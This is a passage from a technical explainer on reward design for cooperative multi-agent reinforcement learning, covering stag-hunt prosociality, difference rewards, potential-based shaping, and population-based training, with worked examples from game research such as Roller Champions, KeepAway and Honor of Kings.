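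OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the original ten-month training run. In a later, shorter run, it began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks, and the agents matched the original team's skill before the planned step to 1. In separate small-scale tests of fixed values, 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. These tests stopped at a skill rating of about 175, while the finished team rated above 250, so OpenAI's expectation that τ = 1 would be best late in training remained a hypothesis.

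OpenAI also tried choosing τ at random from four values for each game and showing it to the agents, hoping they would explore both selfish and selfless styles. It soon decided this wasn't helping.

In all these experiments, the five players ran copies of the same network and improved together, so the results are weak evidence for which τ is best beside a partner who doesn't learn.

The team average also depends on whose rewards it includes at each step. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) compared four reward structures for agents that had to reach goals without colliding and did not all act at the same time. The best results came from rewarding each agent once for reaching its goal and sharing rewards only among the agents that acted at that step.

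### The stag hunt

Blending can also change whether an agent takes a risk that is worthwhile only if its partner takes it too. In the stag hunt, the standard example, two hunters choose at the same time between a stag, which takes two people to catch, and a hare, which one can catch alone. The table gives the learner's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
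|---|---|---|
| Learner hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Learner hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Under individual reward, hunting the stag earns the learner 4p on average and hunting the hare earns 3. The learner should hunt the stag only if p is above 3/4.

If the learner's reward is now the sum of both players' points, hunting the stag earns 8 if the partner joins in and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 + 5p, where p is the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Hunting the hare earns 3 if the partner hunts the stag and 6 otherwise, an average of 6 − 3p. The stag is the better choice when 8p > 3, so the threshold for p falls to 3/8.

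| Partner hunts stag | Individual reward: stag / hare | Summed reward: stag / hare | Effect of summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.8 / 3 | 4 / 5.4 | None: hare both times |
| 50% of the time | 2 / 3 | 5.5 / 4.5 | Learner switches to stag |
| 90% of the time | 3.6 / 3 | 7.5 / 3.3 | None: stag both times |

A designer who tested the new reward only beside the 20% or the 90% partner would conclude that it made no difference.

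Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied the same change of reward when both players are learning. They call an agent prosocial if it maximises

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

With two players, α is half of τ, so full team spirit corresponds to α = 0.5. In the example above, the learner hunts the stag when p > ¾(1 − α). Each increase in α lowers this threshold, so the learner will hunt the stag with slightly less reliable partners.

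If both players learn, they can end up hunting stags together or hares separately, since both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Under individual reward, that action is hunting hares, because hunting the stag is better only when p is above 3/4. Once α passes 1/3, this threshold drops below 1/2 and hunting the stag becomes risk-dominant.

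Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any stag hunt, making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up cooperating. Changing one agent can be enough, because its willingness to hunt stags gives the other a reason to do the same. In their simulations of a simple stag hunt, one prosocial player helped almost as much as two, though neither arrangement guaranteed cooperation.

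Larger groups were harder to influence. In a group of five where four players interacted only with a central one, cooperation became much more likely when the central player was prosocial. When everyone interacted with everyone else, one prosocial player had little effect. In a game where everyone's result depended on whichever of the five players worked least, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

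The researchers also tried multi-step games on a five-by-five grid. In one, picking a ripe plant gave 2 points to each player, while picking a young one gave 1 point to the picker alone. A single prosocial agent helped here, because random play often led to ripe plants and a player could easily learn to wait once its partner did. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest player, who usually met it alone and learned to stay away. One prosocial agent made little difference, and both had to be prosocial to do better.

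These results depend on the partner learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that if the partner won't adapt, an agent does better for itself by being selfish. For example, if the partner hunts stag half the time whatever the learner does, switching from hare to stag lowers the learner's average reward from 3 to 2. A designer who cares about the team would still want the switch, because it raises the partner's average from 1.5 to 3.5.

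Too much prosociality can also hurt the team. At α = 0.8, the learner hunts the stag even with the partner who joins only 20% of the time, and the pair's total falls from 5.4 to 4. The researchers mostly kept α at or below 0.5, where an agent gives up its own points only if the total rises.

### Learning how much to share

The best degree of sharing varies between games, so some researchers have let the agents find it. Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, made each agent's reward a mix of its own, its team's and the whole population's. The main test was Cleanup, a grid game in which agents collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Six agents formed three teams of two.

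With a weight of 0.2 on each agent's own reward and most of the rest shared across the population, the group earned 33% more than under full sharing. Four agents picked apples instead of two.

*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) gives each agent a second policy to set these weights. While the first policy plays the game, the second observes the agent's current sharing weights and can change them every 96 episodes, learning by trial and error which weights earn the most reward.

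The sharing rule stops an agent from drawing on a common pot without contributing to it. Suppose two teammates share only with each other, one putting 80% of its reward into the pot and the other 20%. If the first earns 10 points and the second earns none, the pot holds 8. They divide it in proportion to these sharing weights, so the first takes back 6.4 and the second gets 1.6. With the 2 points it kept, the first ends up with 8.4.

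The agents, which started with full reward sharing and then learned new sharing weights, earned 34.2% more than agents that kept full sharing. A fixed scheme that shared rewards only within each pair earned slightly more than the learning agents but divided rewards less equally. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents from scratch with the learned sharing weights held fixed. These agents earned the most, slightly more than those under the pair-sharing scheme, and divided rewards much more equally.

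The second policy maximises the agent's own blended reward, so it isn't guaranteed to choose weights that are good for the team. The learned weights also suit a population in which every agent learns and shares its reward. The new agents trained under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights would suit a partner who plays differently. A human teammate has no reward signal to share unless the designer defines one.

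### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A difference reward removes the part of the team reward that the agent had no hand in:

D = G(all) − G(all without agent i's action)

G is the team's result. Suppose the learner and its partner both go for the same scoring chance, and the team scores if either succeeds. The learner succeeds 40% of the time, independently of its partner.

| Partner succeeds | Team scores with the learner's attempt | Team scores without it | D |
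|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 90% of the time | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner does the same thing in every row. As the partner improves, the team reward nearly doubles, but the difference reward falls to zero. When the partner would have scored anyway, the difference reward gives the learner almost nothing to learn from.

With fixed partners and a single decision, the difference reward D leaves the best response unchanged. The subtracted term is the same whatever the learner does, so if one action beats another by 0.04 under the team reward, the gap is also 0.04 under D. In the stag hunt, the threshold stays at 3/8. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) states the same property, that any action that improves the agent's difference reward also improves the team's reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent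 Collaboration* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, therefore requires a comparison that doesn't depend on the action the removed agent took.

The difference reward therefore no longer gives idle agents credit for their partners' work, but it doesn't necessarily make them active. If going for the scoring chance also exposes the team's own goal, with an expected loss of 0.05, the learner should hold back under either reward when playing with the 90% partner.

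"Without the agent's action" also needs a definition, because having the agent do nothing can give a different result from removing it. For example, a footballer who stands still may block a shot, but one who is off the pitch can't. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* notes that choosing a default action can be a problem and describes an alternative, which compares the action taken with the average over the agent's own policy.

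Removing an agent can also disrupt its partners. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) removed one agent's findings from the material another agent used to write a medical report. The change in report quality reflected both what the missing findings had contributed and how well the writing agent handled unfamiliar, incomplete input. In a game, a learner would look more valuable if its partner handled its absence badly.

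*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compared reward schemes while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. Eight agents (ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fought a simulated fire. To calculate an agent's difference reward, the simulator replayed each step without that agent's firefighting action and measured how much more burned. The score is the burning time averaged over the map, so lower is better.

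| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Individual reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replays | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each reward, using the same eight random seeds. The replayed difference reward beat each alternative on every seed. It also kept its lead when the rules changed so that ground crews had to carry water and could start firebreaks in more places. When two agents treat the same cell, the individual reward gives both full credit, while the difference reward gives neither any credit because one treatment would have been enough.

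That last feature can be a weakness, because two agents that duplicate each other's work both earn zero even though one of them was needed. The opposite problem arises when a task needs several agents at once. If it takes three and only two are present, removing either changes nothing, so neither earns anything. Moghaddasi describes an earlier method, D++, that addresses this by adding imaginary copies of an agent and measuring how much the result improves.

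The replays also have to repeat the same random events. When Moghaddasi used different random events in the two versions of a step, the variance of the difference reward rose 934-fold and nearly half the values were negative, even though firefighting can't increase burning in this simulator. A studio that owns its game engine may be able to save and replay a match this way, but each agent needs an extra simulation at every step.

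COMA, a well-known method, uses a neural network to estimate the missing comparison with less computation. In the wildfire test, it did no better than the team reward. The four networks that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's return well, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Half of the teams trained this way got stuck on policies that could no longer change, but removing the cause didn't improve the score.

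Moghaddasi's difference reward counts effects only one step ahead. A crew gets no reward when it builds a firebreak that will stop the fire ten steps later. In the one fire shown in detail, ground crews trained with this reward favoured putting water directly on the flames. In football, a run that creates space for a later goal could likewise go unrewarded. The cancellation that preserves the best response also holds only within a step. The learner's earlier actions change the situations from which later comparisons start, so a sum of one-step difference rewards can favour a different policy than the team reward does.

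### Paying for a human teammate's gain

A simulator can't replay a person to find out what they would have done without help, so Gao, Liu and colleagues at Tencent estimated it in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024). They used the game Honor of Kings, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They started with Wukong, an existing agent trained to win, and wanted it to help a human teammate enjoy the game.

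The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The most popular goal, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, which measures individual performance. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, collect resources and have "highlights", such as killing several opponents in quick succession. The researchers turned these four goals into a reward based on what the human achieved.

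Training used a model that imitates skilled human players, and it had two stages:

1. Wukong played alongside the human model without learning. A neural network used these games to predict how many goal points the human would earn from each situation. This prediction is the baseline.
2. The agent then trained with the human model. Its gain was the human's goal points minus the baseline, and training favoured actions whose gain exceeded the average for helpful actions. The agent also kept its original reward for winning, and half of its training games had no human model.

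Suppose a strong player would earn 6 points beside Wukong and 7 with help, while a novice would earn 2 and 5. An agent that received the human's points directly would get 6 for ignoring the strong player and 5 for helping the novice. An agent rewarded for the human's gain would get 0 for ignoring the strong player, 1 for helping that player and 3 for helping the novice. The baseline network's input also includes how the human has been playing, so it can adjust its prediction to the person.

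Gao and colleagues compared this agent with one that received the human's points directly. Both improved the human model's results on the four goals, but the directly rewarded agent followed the human for the whole game and won far fewer matches. The researchers attribute this to the agent receiving points even when it hadn't helped.

As with the difference reward, subtracting a baseline shouldn't in theory change which actions are best, because the prediction depends on the situation and not on what the agent does next. The gap between the two agents probably came from noise in training, or from a filter the researchers describe for discarding actions with no positive gain. The experiment supports the complete method better than the subtraction alone.

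The researchers then tested the new agent and Wukong with the 30 players. Half of the players were in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing which type the agents were.

| Players | Agent | Matches won | MVP score | Highlights | Share of team fights | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Wukong | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.3 |
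| Top 1% | Human gain | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 6.28 |
| Top 30% | Wukong | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 4.98 |
| Top 30% | Human gain | 30% | 9.1 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 5.8 |

With the new agent, the weaker group did better on all four personal goals than the stronger group did with Wukong. Both groups preferred the new agent, even though they won less often with it. If the players split their matches evenly between the agents, each winning percentage comes from 150 matches, and chance could easily produce drops of four or five points. But the new agent also won slightly less often over 10,000 simulated games, so it probably does lower the win rate somewhat.

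A designer can limit that loss by having the agent help the human only when it estimates that the team's position is above a chosen threshold. In simulations, the team won more matches when the threshold was higher, but the human model's personal results were worse.

The agent adjusts to how well each person plays, but it pursues the same four goals with the same weights for everyone. A player who would rather guard the base than collect highlights might gain little from its help.

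## Adding bonuses without changing the goal

### Bonuses in Roller Champions

Designers often want to add bonuses for behaviour such as passing, because it should help the team or make the agents more fun to play with. At the game company Ubisoft, such bonuses made agents stop scoring.

In the game Roller Champions, two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A team has to carry the ball through a series of checkpoints in order, which opens the goal for that team alone. It can then score, or skate more laps for extra points and risk losing all its progress if the opponents take the ball. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents for the game with PPO and self-play. Everyone on a team received the same reward: 2 for each point scored, and 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint passed.

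The researchers added a bonus for passing and one for skating on the walls. In both cases the agents quickly unlearned scoring and collected bonuses instead. The wall bonus went only to the player with the ball and was at most 0.003, so a player would have to collect the maximum almost 670 times to match the reward for a single point. But the bonus was available immediately, while a goal took a long sequence of actions. A goal also ended the training episode, so scoring stopped the agents from collecting more bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes for this reason. It is unclear whether collecting wall bonuses was the best policy under the new reward, or just one that the agents found easily and then stuck to.

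Both behaviours appeared anyway when the researchers rewarded only checkpoints and goals. The agents skated on the walls to avoid opponents. One player would often take the ball through two checkpoints and pass to a teammate waiting at the third. Coordinated moves like this appeared after about 30 million training steps, or 30 hours. The original reward already favoured passing and wall skating when they helped the team score, whereas the bonuses rewarded them even when they didn't help.

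Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recounts an older example in which a single agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination received extra reward for staying balanced. The agent learned to ride in circles, which earned more reward than heading for the destination, and it never arrived.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When play moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives

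F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to its usual reward.

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0.2 when the ball is in midfield and 0.5 when it is near the opponents' goal. A pass forward adds 0.3 to the reward and a pass back subtracts 0.3, so the players gain nothing by passing back and forth. With a flat bonus of 0.1 per pass, ten passes would add as much reward as a goal, wherever the ball ended up.

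The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

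Shaping still helps because it changes when the reward arrives. The agent gets a bonus as soon as the ball moves forward and loses it later, so it doesn't have to wait for a goal to learn that moving forward was useful.

The closer the potential is to the state's true value, the more the agent can learn from a single step. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that if the potential equals the expected return under the best policy, the immediate reward alone identifies the best action. For the lone footballer in the three-zone example, those expected returns were about 0.86 in the player's own half and 0.98 in midfield, with γ = 0.9. If the designer uses them as potentials, going forward from the player's own half gives an average reward of 0 at the next step, while staying there gives about −0.09.

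Designers don't know these values before training, so they have to approximate them. In a team game, the values depend on the partner. Having the ball in midfield is worth more with a teammate who runs forward for a pass than with one who stays back. A potential that speeds up learning with one partner may slow it down with another, even though it doesn't change the best response to either.

A one-time bonus also stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out, it can still change which outcome the agent prefers. Suppose an agent in Google Research Football has collected five of the ten 0.1 bonuses for moving the ball forward, and can shoot with a 25% chance of scoring. A goal is worth 1 and would also bring the other five bonuses, so the shot is worth 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Dribbling safely through three more regions and then shooting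 with a 15% chance of scoring is worth 0.3 + 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.48, so the agent dribbles even though the team then scores less often.

### The discount and the last state

The cancellation works only if the shaping uses the same γ as the learner. Suppose the learner's discount factor is 0.95, but the designer leaves γ out of the shaping and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The correct formula subtracts 0.025 for every step the agent waits in a state with potential 0.5, but the mismatched one subtracts nothing. Over a very long wait, the missing penalties add up to 0.5 after discounting, which is half the reward for a goal.

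Ritz, Phan and colleagues (*SAT-MARL*, 2020) used this mismatched combination in most of their experiments with a simulated factory, where agents moved items between machines. They acknowledged that it broke the guarantee, but judged from a further experiment with matching values that the practical effect was negligible. Their setting is a weak test for games because the changes in potential were the agents' entire reward, so there was no separate reward for results that the shaping could have distorted.

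The potential also has to be zero when an episode ends. Suppose γ is 1, scoring is worth 1, and the agent has the ball in front of the goal with time for one more action. The potential there is 0.8. A shot scores 20% of the time and leaves the ball in a state with zero potential whether or not it scores, so shooting is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the agent holds the ball and the potential stays at 0.8, holding is worth 0, which makes it better than shooting. If the potential drops to zero when the episode ends, holding is worth −0.8, and shooting is better by 0.2, just as it is without shaping.

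Devlin recommends adding an extra state with zero potential after the last step of each episode. Skipping this state causes less error when γ is below 1 and episodes are long. In a 400-step game of Overcooked with γ = 0.99, only 1.8% of the final potential would remain. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when episodes are finite, the only requirement on Φ itself is that it be zero at the end. A potential that meets this requirement can be a very poor guide to the game without changing the best policy.

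The possession rewards in STS2 almost have this form. If the potential is 0.8 when the agent has the ball and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, the agent gains 0.8 when it wins the ball and loses 0.8 when it loses the ball. In STS2, though, an agent that still has the ball at the end of the match keeps the 0.8. With a proper potential, it would lose the 0.8 whether it scored, lost the ball or ran out of time. Stalling would then earn nothing extra, and trying to score would be better even with a small chance of success, ignoring what the opponents might do with the ball afterwards. The PPO agent that learned to stall might still have stalled, since it had already missed a better policy under its actual reward.

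### Best responses and equilibria

When the partner and opponents are fixed, potential-based shaping leaves the learner's best response unchanged. This is true even if the partner reacts to earlier play, because the potentials cancel along every possible sequence of states.

In the earlier attack-or-cover example, covering beside the attacking partner earned 0.54 and attacking earned 0. If play starts in a state with potential 0.2, shaping lowers both returns by 0.2, to 0.34 and −0.2, so covering is still better by 0.54. No potential can make attacking the better choice, whereas a flat bonus of more than 1.08 per shot did.

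With several learners, the guarantee applies to the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved this from the result for fixed partners. An equilibrium consists of best responses, so shaping that preserves every agent's best responses, whatever the others do, also preserves the equilibria. Each agent can have its own potential or none. Garrido-Merchán stresses that each potential must depend on the state, not on the other agents' actions. A potential can use a partner's position, for example, because that is part of the state.

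Lu and colleagues proved the same result in a different way. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be player i's expected return if the players take the joint action a in state s and then follow an equilibrium. Let Vᵢ(s) be the player's expected return from state s in that equilibrium. The proof has three main steps:

1. In equilibrium, player i can't raise its average Qᵢ in any state by changing its own policy. Subtracting Φᵢ(s) lowers the value of every action in that state equally, so this remains true.
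2. Qᵢ(s, a) equals the expected value of Rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′), where Rᵢ is the player's reward. Subtracting Φᵢ(s), and both adding and subtracting γΦᵢ(s′), gives

   Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s) = E[Rᵢ + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) + γ(Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′))].

3. This is the equation for action values in the shaped game, with the shaping reward added to Rᵢ. The original policies therefore form an equilibrium there too. The same argument with −Φᵢ leads back to the original game.

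Lu and colleagues also proved that no other shaping reward based on the two states can guarantee this in every game. Suppose a player can go from A to C directly or through B, and the shaping pays Δ more for the route through B than a potential would allow. They construct a game that pays Δ/2 more for the direct route. The player should go directly, but the shaping makes the route through B better by Δ/2. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for an extra pass would cause an unnecessary pass if playing directly was worth only 0.05 more.

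The proof shows that such a game exists, not that every other bonus causes trouble in any given game. In the earlier passing example, a flat bonus of 0.2 didn't change the midfielder's behaviour with either teammate.

These proofs assume a potential that stays fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantees to potentials that change. The terms still cancel only if the designer subtracts the potential the old state had when the agent arrived there, rather than recalculating it with the new function. Automatic methods can therefore revise the potential during training. One automatic method, *LLM-ALSO* (2026), restricts its search to potential-based rewards to make exploitation less likely. Another, *ARMS* (2026), also relies on the argument that unchanged best responses imply unchanged equilibria.

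### Which equilibrium the team reaches

Shaping can still change how well a team ends up playing, because a game can have several equilibria. In the earlier passing example, the midfielder should pass if the teammate runs more than half the time. Suppose shaping for advanced positions makes the teammate run 60% of the time early in training, instead of 40%. If the midfielder learns next, it learns to pass, and the pair ends up scoring on 90% of attacks instead of 60%. A potential that favoured staying back could have the opposite effect.

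Devlin and Kudenko proved that, for Q-learning with a table of values, a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimates for state s. The agent therefore explores differently, which gives its partners different experiences to learn from.

Devlin demonstrated this in a small coordination game. The first player chooses between a safe route worth 5 and a risky one. On the risky route, both players receive 10 if they then choose the same action, and lose 10 if they don't. If the partner chooses at random, the risky route is worth 0 on average. It is better than the safe route only when the players match more than 75% of the time.

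Without shaping, fewer than 10% of the pairs learned to coordinate on the risky route. A potential that favoured successful coordination raised this share significantly, and one that favoured choosing different actions raised it even more. The second potential led the players to try the risky route more often, and there they discovered that matching their actions earned a higher reward. When the potential favoured the safe route, the pairs always learned to take it. None of the potentials led any pair to settle on mismatched actions, which are not an equilibrium.

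Devlin also tested shaping in KeepAway, a simulated football task in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers in a small area. The keepers learned where to move when they didn't have the ball, while scripts controlled the keeper with the ball and both takers. To encourage the keepers to spread out, Devlin set the potential to the sum of the distances between the keeper closest to the ball and each of the other two. Devlin repeated each experiment 30 times with two ways of describing the state. The shaped keepers held the ball significantly longer by the end of training with one description (p = 1 × 10⁻⁸), but the improvement was less certain with the other (p = 0.07). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if shaping had no effect.

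In TakeAway, the takers learned and the keepers followed scripts. The takers lost 1 point for every cycle of play and received 10 for winning the ball. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) report in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* that on a 20 by 20 metre pitch, takers without shaping won the ball after an average of 4.8 seconds, so the task was already easy. Shaping made no significant difference on that pitch or on one of 30 by 30 metres.

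On larger pitches, the results depended on the number of players. The table uses results from Devlin's thesis to compare takers shaped to spread out with unshaped takers late in training.

| Takers v keepers | 40 × 40 m | 50 × 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 v 3 | Worse (p < 0.005) | No clear difference (p > 0.1) |
| 3 v 4 | Better (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸) | Better (p < 0.03) |
| 4 v 5 | Better (p = 0.007) | Better (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵) |

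On the 40-metre pitch, the two takers played better at first with shaping. After two hours of training, the shaped and unshaped teams were equal, and after eight hours the unshaped team was significantly better. A designer who stopped the comparison after an hour would have chosen shaping, which eventually led to worse play. On the 50-metre pitch, the shaped teams stayed ahead for about eight hours before the unshaped team caught up.

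Devlin also tried using rewards to encourage roles. One taker gained a reward for switching from marking a keeper to tackling, and lost the same amount for switching back. The other takers were rewarded for switching to marking and penalised for switching to tackling. This method scores actions as well as states, and Devlin notes that it hasn't been proven safe, although no one had published a counterexample. Pairs of takers on the 50-metre pitch kept almost entirely to their roles but left them when another action was better. The method worked less well in larger teams because the reward didn't depend on which keeper a taker marked, so the markers kept switching between keepers.

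These experiments show that shaping can change a team's final performance, but they are weaker evidence that it did so by selecting a different equilibrium. Devlin measured how long each side kept the ball, not whether the final policies were best responses to one another. It is also unclear from the account of the football experiments whether the potential was zero at the end of each episode. Since γ was 1, any remaining potential would have counted in full, so some of the effect could have come from a changed goal.

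A further experiment shows why a potential should take the partner's job into account. Two agents had to collect six flags, and both received 100 points for each flag the pair collected. Devlin gave each agent a potential that rose as the agent completed the steps of a plan. The agents consistently learned to collect all six flags when their plans divided the flags between them. When each agent's plan was to collect every flag itself, they did better than without shaping but significantly worse than with the divided plans.

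*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) treats the choice of equilibrium as a separate design problem. A fixed potential can lead agents to a less desirable equilibrium, so the paper proposes adjusting the shaping to steer them towards a better one.

### Changing the goal on purpose

Potential-based shaping still allows an agent to play differently with different partners. In the passing example, it subtracts the same amount from the returns for passing and dribbling, so the midfielder should still pass to the frequent runner and dribble when playing with the other teammate. If the game has several good ways to divide the work, shaping may influence which one a learning team adopts, but it can't make defending the best response to a fixed partner when attacking earns a higher return.

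Potential-based shaping doesn't determine which agents deserve credit for a team's success. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining it with a method that does, such as difference rewards. The paper warns that other bonuses for individual agents can encourage free-riding or lock in bad conventions.

A designer who wants a particular style of play, whether or not it helps the team, has to change the goal. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of rewarding one agent when another does well. This may be a sensible choice, but it creates a different game with different equilibria, so the designer should report it as a change to the problem, not as a way to speed up learning.

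Capping the style bonuses limits how much they can lower an agent's original return. If an agent can collect between 0 and B bonus points per match, its best response under the new reward can lower that return by at most B, because a larger loss would outweigh all the bonuses it could collect. With a cap of 0.05 and a reward of 1 per goal, the agent loses at most 0.05 goals per match on average, with any fixed partner. The cap doesn't prevent an agent from getting stuck on a poor policy during training, as the Roller Champions agents may have done.

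Iskander and colleagues had more success when they changed how much the agents cared about the other team's success. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty equal to that reward times a multiplier:

| Penalty multiplier | Resulting play |
|---|---|
| 1 (zero-sum) | Cautious and defensive; never tried for goals worth several points |
| 0.5 | Balanced; often tried for these goals and defended well |
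| 0 | Quickly learned to score these goals, but took longer to learn to defend |

The researchers used the multiplier to create agents of different difficulty. Without penalties, the two teams had less reason to stop each other from scoring, and the researchers found that self-play helped keep the teams from cooperating.

An invented example shows how the multiplier can change the best choice. A team can score one point immediately for a reward of 2, or skate more laps for a three-point goal worth 6. It completes the laps 45% of the time; otherwise the opponents take the ball and score one point. With multiplier m, and ignoring checkpoint rewards, continuing is worth

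0.45 × 6 − 0.55 × 2m = 2.7 − 1.1m.

Continuing is worth 2.7 without a penalty, 2.15 with half the penalty and 1.6 with the full penalty. The team should continue in the first two cases and score immediately in the third. With stronger teammates who complete the laps 60% of the time, continuing is worth 2.8 even with the full penalty, so that team should continue under the same penalty that makes the first team score immediately.

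## Tuning the weights while the team is learning

### Why a fixed weight goes stale

The effect of a shaping weight depends on how often the rewarded event happens, and that changes as the teammates improve.

Suppose a player near the goal can either shoot, which scores 30% of the time, or pass. If the teammate controls the pass, the team scores 25% of the time. A goal gives each player a reward of 1, and the designer has added a bonus of 0.15 for each completed pass.

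| Teammate controls | Value of passing | Value of shooting | Best choice | Team scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of passes | 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 0.16 | 0.30 | Shoot | 30% |
| 90% of passes | 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 0.36 | 0.30 | Pass | 22.5% |

The bonus does no harm while the teammate is a beginner, but the team scores fewer goals with it once the teammate has learned to control the ball.

A weight's effect can also shrink as a teammate improves. If chasing the ball beside a beginner wins the learner 0.5 extra balls per spell, a reward of 0.8 per ball won adds 0.4 to the value of chasing. Beside a teammate who usually reaches the ball first, chasing might win only 0.1 extra balls per spell, so the same reward adds 0.08.

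Figures in *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration* (Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues, 2025) show how far a weight can be out of proportion. The researchers, at Electronic Arts, trained eleven-a-side teams in Google Research Football using the reward function of TiZero, an earlier method that takes about 40 days to train. The function gives 1 point for a goal and 0.05 for a completed pass. After about a week of training, their basic agents completed 16 passes per match against a scripted opponent but scored only about once in 50 matches. Passing was therefore worth about 0.8 points per match and scoring about 0.02, before deductions for the opponents' rewards. The same weights would be much better balanced for a team that scored often.

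One remedy is to change the weights on a schedule, as Carroll and colleagues did when they steadily reduced the Overcooked bonuses to zero. The designer then has to guess in advance how quickly the team will improve. Population-based training instead adjusts the weights based on match results.

### Population-based training step by step

Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind applied this method to simulated two-against-two football in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019). Each player has a round body with two fixed arms. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by spinning. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

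Each agent's reward had four parts, or channels: scoring, conceding, the player's speed towards the ball, and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Each channel j had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ, so the agent learned to maximise the expected value of

Σ αⱼ × (rⱼ now + γⱼ × rⱼ at the next step + γⱼ² × rⱼ at the step after + …).

With separate discount factors, an agent can plan far ahead for goals while considering only the next moment when it runs for the ball.

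Neither speed reward pays for teamwork, and neither comes with the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The reward for approaching the ball is never negative, so an agent could run in, back away at no cost and run in again. The researchers relied on selection to keep such weights in check:

1. Create 32 agents and give each one randomly chosen settings, including its reward weights, discount factors and learning rate.
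2. For each match, draw four agents at random and put them in two teams. Each agent learns from its own experience, using its own reward weights.
3. After the match, update the agents' Elo ratings. Elo, a rating system from chess, predicts that a player rated d points below its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).
4. When an agent has trained for long enough, compare it with another agent drawn at random. If its predicted win rate is below 47%, which means that it trails by about 21 points, replace its neural networks with copies of the other agent's.
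5. For each of its settings, toss a coin to decide whether it keeps its own value or takes the other agent's.
6. Give each setting a 10% chance of a random change, on a scale of 20%, and resume training.

The ratings depend only on match results. An agent that puts a high weight on chasing the ball may collect plenty of reward, but it keeps that weight only if it also wins.

A single result is weak evidence about one agent, because it also depends on a random teammate, two opponents and luck. The researchers therefore made the ratings move slowly. Beating an equally rated team adds only 0.05 points, so a 21-point gap takes hundreds of matches to develop.

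### From chasing to passing

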